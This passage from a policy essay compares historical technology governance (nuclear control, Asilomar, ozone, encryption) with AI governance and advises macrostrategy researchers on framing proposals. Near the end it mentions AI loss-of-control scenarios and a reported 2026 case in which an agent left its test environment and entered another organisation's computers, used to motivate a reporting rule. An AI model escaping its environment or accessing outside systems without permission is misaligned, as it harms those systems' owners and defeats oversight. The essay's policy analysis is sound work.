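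AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that an old AI model does not transform a country's position the way even an old, crude nuclear weapon does. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own.

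The article concedes that superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, but calls the idea unproven. Many macrostrategy researchers take this possibility most seriously. Much of the dispute about the nuclear analogy is therefore about how powerful AI will become, which history cannot settle.

### Reading several cases together

A researcher who studies only one precedent may mistake its peculiarities for general rules. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by historians in Issues in Science and Technology, compares nuclear secrecy and gene splicing with the polygraph (lie detector). In the 1920s an American federal court ruled that scientific evidence must come from methods that scientists generally accept, which kept most polygraph results out of trials. But employers could still use the machine, and by 1983 they were giving job applicants more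 than a million tests a year. A rule that covers only one group of users, such as courts or holders of federal grants, may leave the technology free to spread elsewhere.

The historians conclude that researchers cannot police themselves adequately, that outsiders should take part in oversight, and that reviews should recur. Their example of outside involvement is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which became a centre of biotechnology after its residents helped write the rules. But Harvard and MIT were already there, so the city might have done as well without the residents' board.

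Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them." If dangerous AI needs rare and expensive equipment, he thinks parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If AI poses little risk, private standards bodies like those that run the internet may be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap, he prefers trusted scientific bodies that help researchers agree on norms. AI already fits more than one of these descriptions, because the most capable models need vast data centres but anyone can download many less capable ones.

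His classifications are open to dispute. For example, he lists early genetic engineering as having no military use, despite the Soviet weapons programme.

RAND has also tested whether history helps people to plan. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop with 12 participants, including two former members of Congress. Two groups each received a scenario of a good future with AI in 2045 and worked backwards to the steps that might lead there. In the morning they spent much of their time challenging the scenarios. After a talk on three cases from industrial history, they discussed institutions and regulation more broadly. The talk may have helped, but the participants had also spent the morning getting used to the task, and there was no comparison group. The organisers call the workshop a pilot and recommend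 that future ones measure the effect properly.

### Where AI differs

The NIH could make rules for gene splicing because it paid for most of the research, but private companies pay for most advanced AI. American controls on encryption may be a closer parallel. The government restricted exports but could not stop people from sharing the software, and a trained AI model is also a file that people can copy. Vermeer links flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations to the weaker encryption that companies made for export.

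AI also changes quickly. The 1985 ozone assessment took more than a year to write, but the chemistry stayed the same during that time. A year-long study of AI models may describe systems that nobody uses any more. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that governance must work at "software speed", though few legislatures or treaty bodies have ever done so.

The 1974 pause delayed research whose benefits were still to come, whereas a pause in AI could cost companies revenue and deprive people of tools they use every day. CFCs were useful too, but manufacturers could replace them with other chemicals.

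Rivalry between states may be the largest obstacle. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons fits this pattern, since he kept nuclear ones. Agreement among scientists does not solve the problem. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was using the technique discussed there to develop weapons.

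Finally, governments have no agreed quantity to measure for AI, whereas they can measure chlorine for ozone depletion and carbon dioxide for climate change. Compute is the closest equivalent, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger as algorithms improve. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) adds that "AI safety" means at least four different things in different communities, so people who agree to improve it may not share a goal.

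AI resembles the ozone case in one helpful respect. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a government can still meet with all of them at once.

### Choices for macrostrategy researchers

These differences affect which lessons a researcher can use. One lesson that carries over well is to turn a long-range argument into a decision somebody faces now. Berg's committee, for example, named particular experiments that people could do with equipment they already had. Vermeer doubts that vague or speculative risks can produce a strong consensus. But focusing on a present decision can leave out whatever does not fit it. At Asilomar, that included weapons and almost everything more than a few years away.

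The evidence for drafting options before a policy window opens is more mixed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the years from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously considered plans for nuclear control that would normally have seemed naive. That favours having a plan ready. But Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for gene splicing, and the scientists at Asilomar still agreed on workable rules within days. They could adapt existing methods for handling germs, whereas AI researchers have fewer established practices to borrow. A prepared plan can also be the wrong one, as when the American government responded to the anthrax attacks with smallpox vaccine.

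A standing assessment could keep options up to date. The Technology Policy Institute proposes a permanent, independent research institution, citing RAND's part in nuclear strategy as a precedent. Such a body could develop a common vocabulary before a crisis. But it might drift towards questions that matter more to its researchers than to officials, as the American acid rain programme did. Giving it a fixed list of decisions to inform and having outsiders review its work regularly would reduce that risk.

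Researchers achieved their clearest success on AI, the 2022 export controls, by working through insiders, but insiders can lose their posts at the next election or become targets. After the Second World War, members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists successfully lobbied for civilian control of nuclear technology. The FBI and a congressional committee then targeted them with leaks and accusations of communist sympathies. A trusted outside body such as the National Academies offers more protection, though it usually works more slowly.

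Researchers who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still support the same rule. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. A more recent example is the mixed coalition behind California's SB 53.

Stix and Maas cite the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley over nanotechnology as a warning. The field kept its funding, but the quarrel made it harder to get a fair review of Drexler's machines. Broad coalitions also have a drawback, because they tend to agree on mild measures, as the terms of SB 53 show.

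The hardest choice is whether to withhold an idea that could speed up a race. A forecast that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate its rivals gives every government a reason to hurry, much as the atomic warnings of 1939 and 1940 did. But secrecy has a poor record. Hatz reports Ord's conclusion that even wartime security would leave rival AI teams close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages both deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation. It also keeps outsiders from correcting mistakes. A narrower rule would be easier to defend if it withheld only the technical details that would help someone build a dangerous system and allowed the reasons for restraint to be published. This rule would not settle every case, since Frisch and Peierls's calculation was both a warning and the start of a design.

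### From an abstract claim to a proposal

Officials cannot vote on the claim that a very capable AI might escape its developers' control, and that the developers would have only one chance to prevent it. A researcher could begin by describing a smaller, earlier version of that failure, such as an agent that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's computers, which happened in 2026.

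The researcher's next step is to find someone with a relevant decision to make. For example, the California legislature could change the definition in SB 53 that lets developers leave a loss of control unreported if it injures nobody. The researcher might draft a one-sentence amendment requiring developers to report within 15 days whenever their model enters an outside computer system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

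The draft would need a limit, because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in their models, and thousands of harmless attempts could obscure the serious cases. Counting only models that reach an outside system would exclude most of these attempts. The researcher should then check the wording against known events, such as the Hugging Face incident, which it would have covered. The burden on companies should be modest, since they have already disclosed several such cases. The same sentence could go into the minimum standards due under the White House accord, so the work could still be used after a defeat in California.

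This proposal is far weaker than the original warning. It would not stop an escape, and a catastrophic failure might come without smaller failures first. But it would give officials a number to track, and researchers could say in advance what level would justify stricter rules.

### When a dated forecast fails

A forecast with a date gives officials something to plan around, but if the date proves wrong, they may dismiss the argument too. The White House's angry reaction to the revised date of *AI 2027* showed this risk.

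A forecast can turn out wrong because governments acted on the warning. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, so the forecast may have failed partly because governments took the danger seriously. Researchers can rarely prove this about a particular warning, and officials who feel misled may dismiss the warning as a mistake without waiting for proof.

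One alternative is to replace the date with a condition, as companies' safety frameworks do when they require new protections once a model reaches a certain ability. A condition cannot expire, but officials can put off preparing for it indefinitely. Another alternative is to spread the probability over many years. The survey that Beckstead and Ord quoted, for example, gave only even odds for a date decades away. That forecast could not have been proved wrong in any single year, but it also gave the British government little reason to act in 2014.
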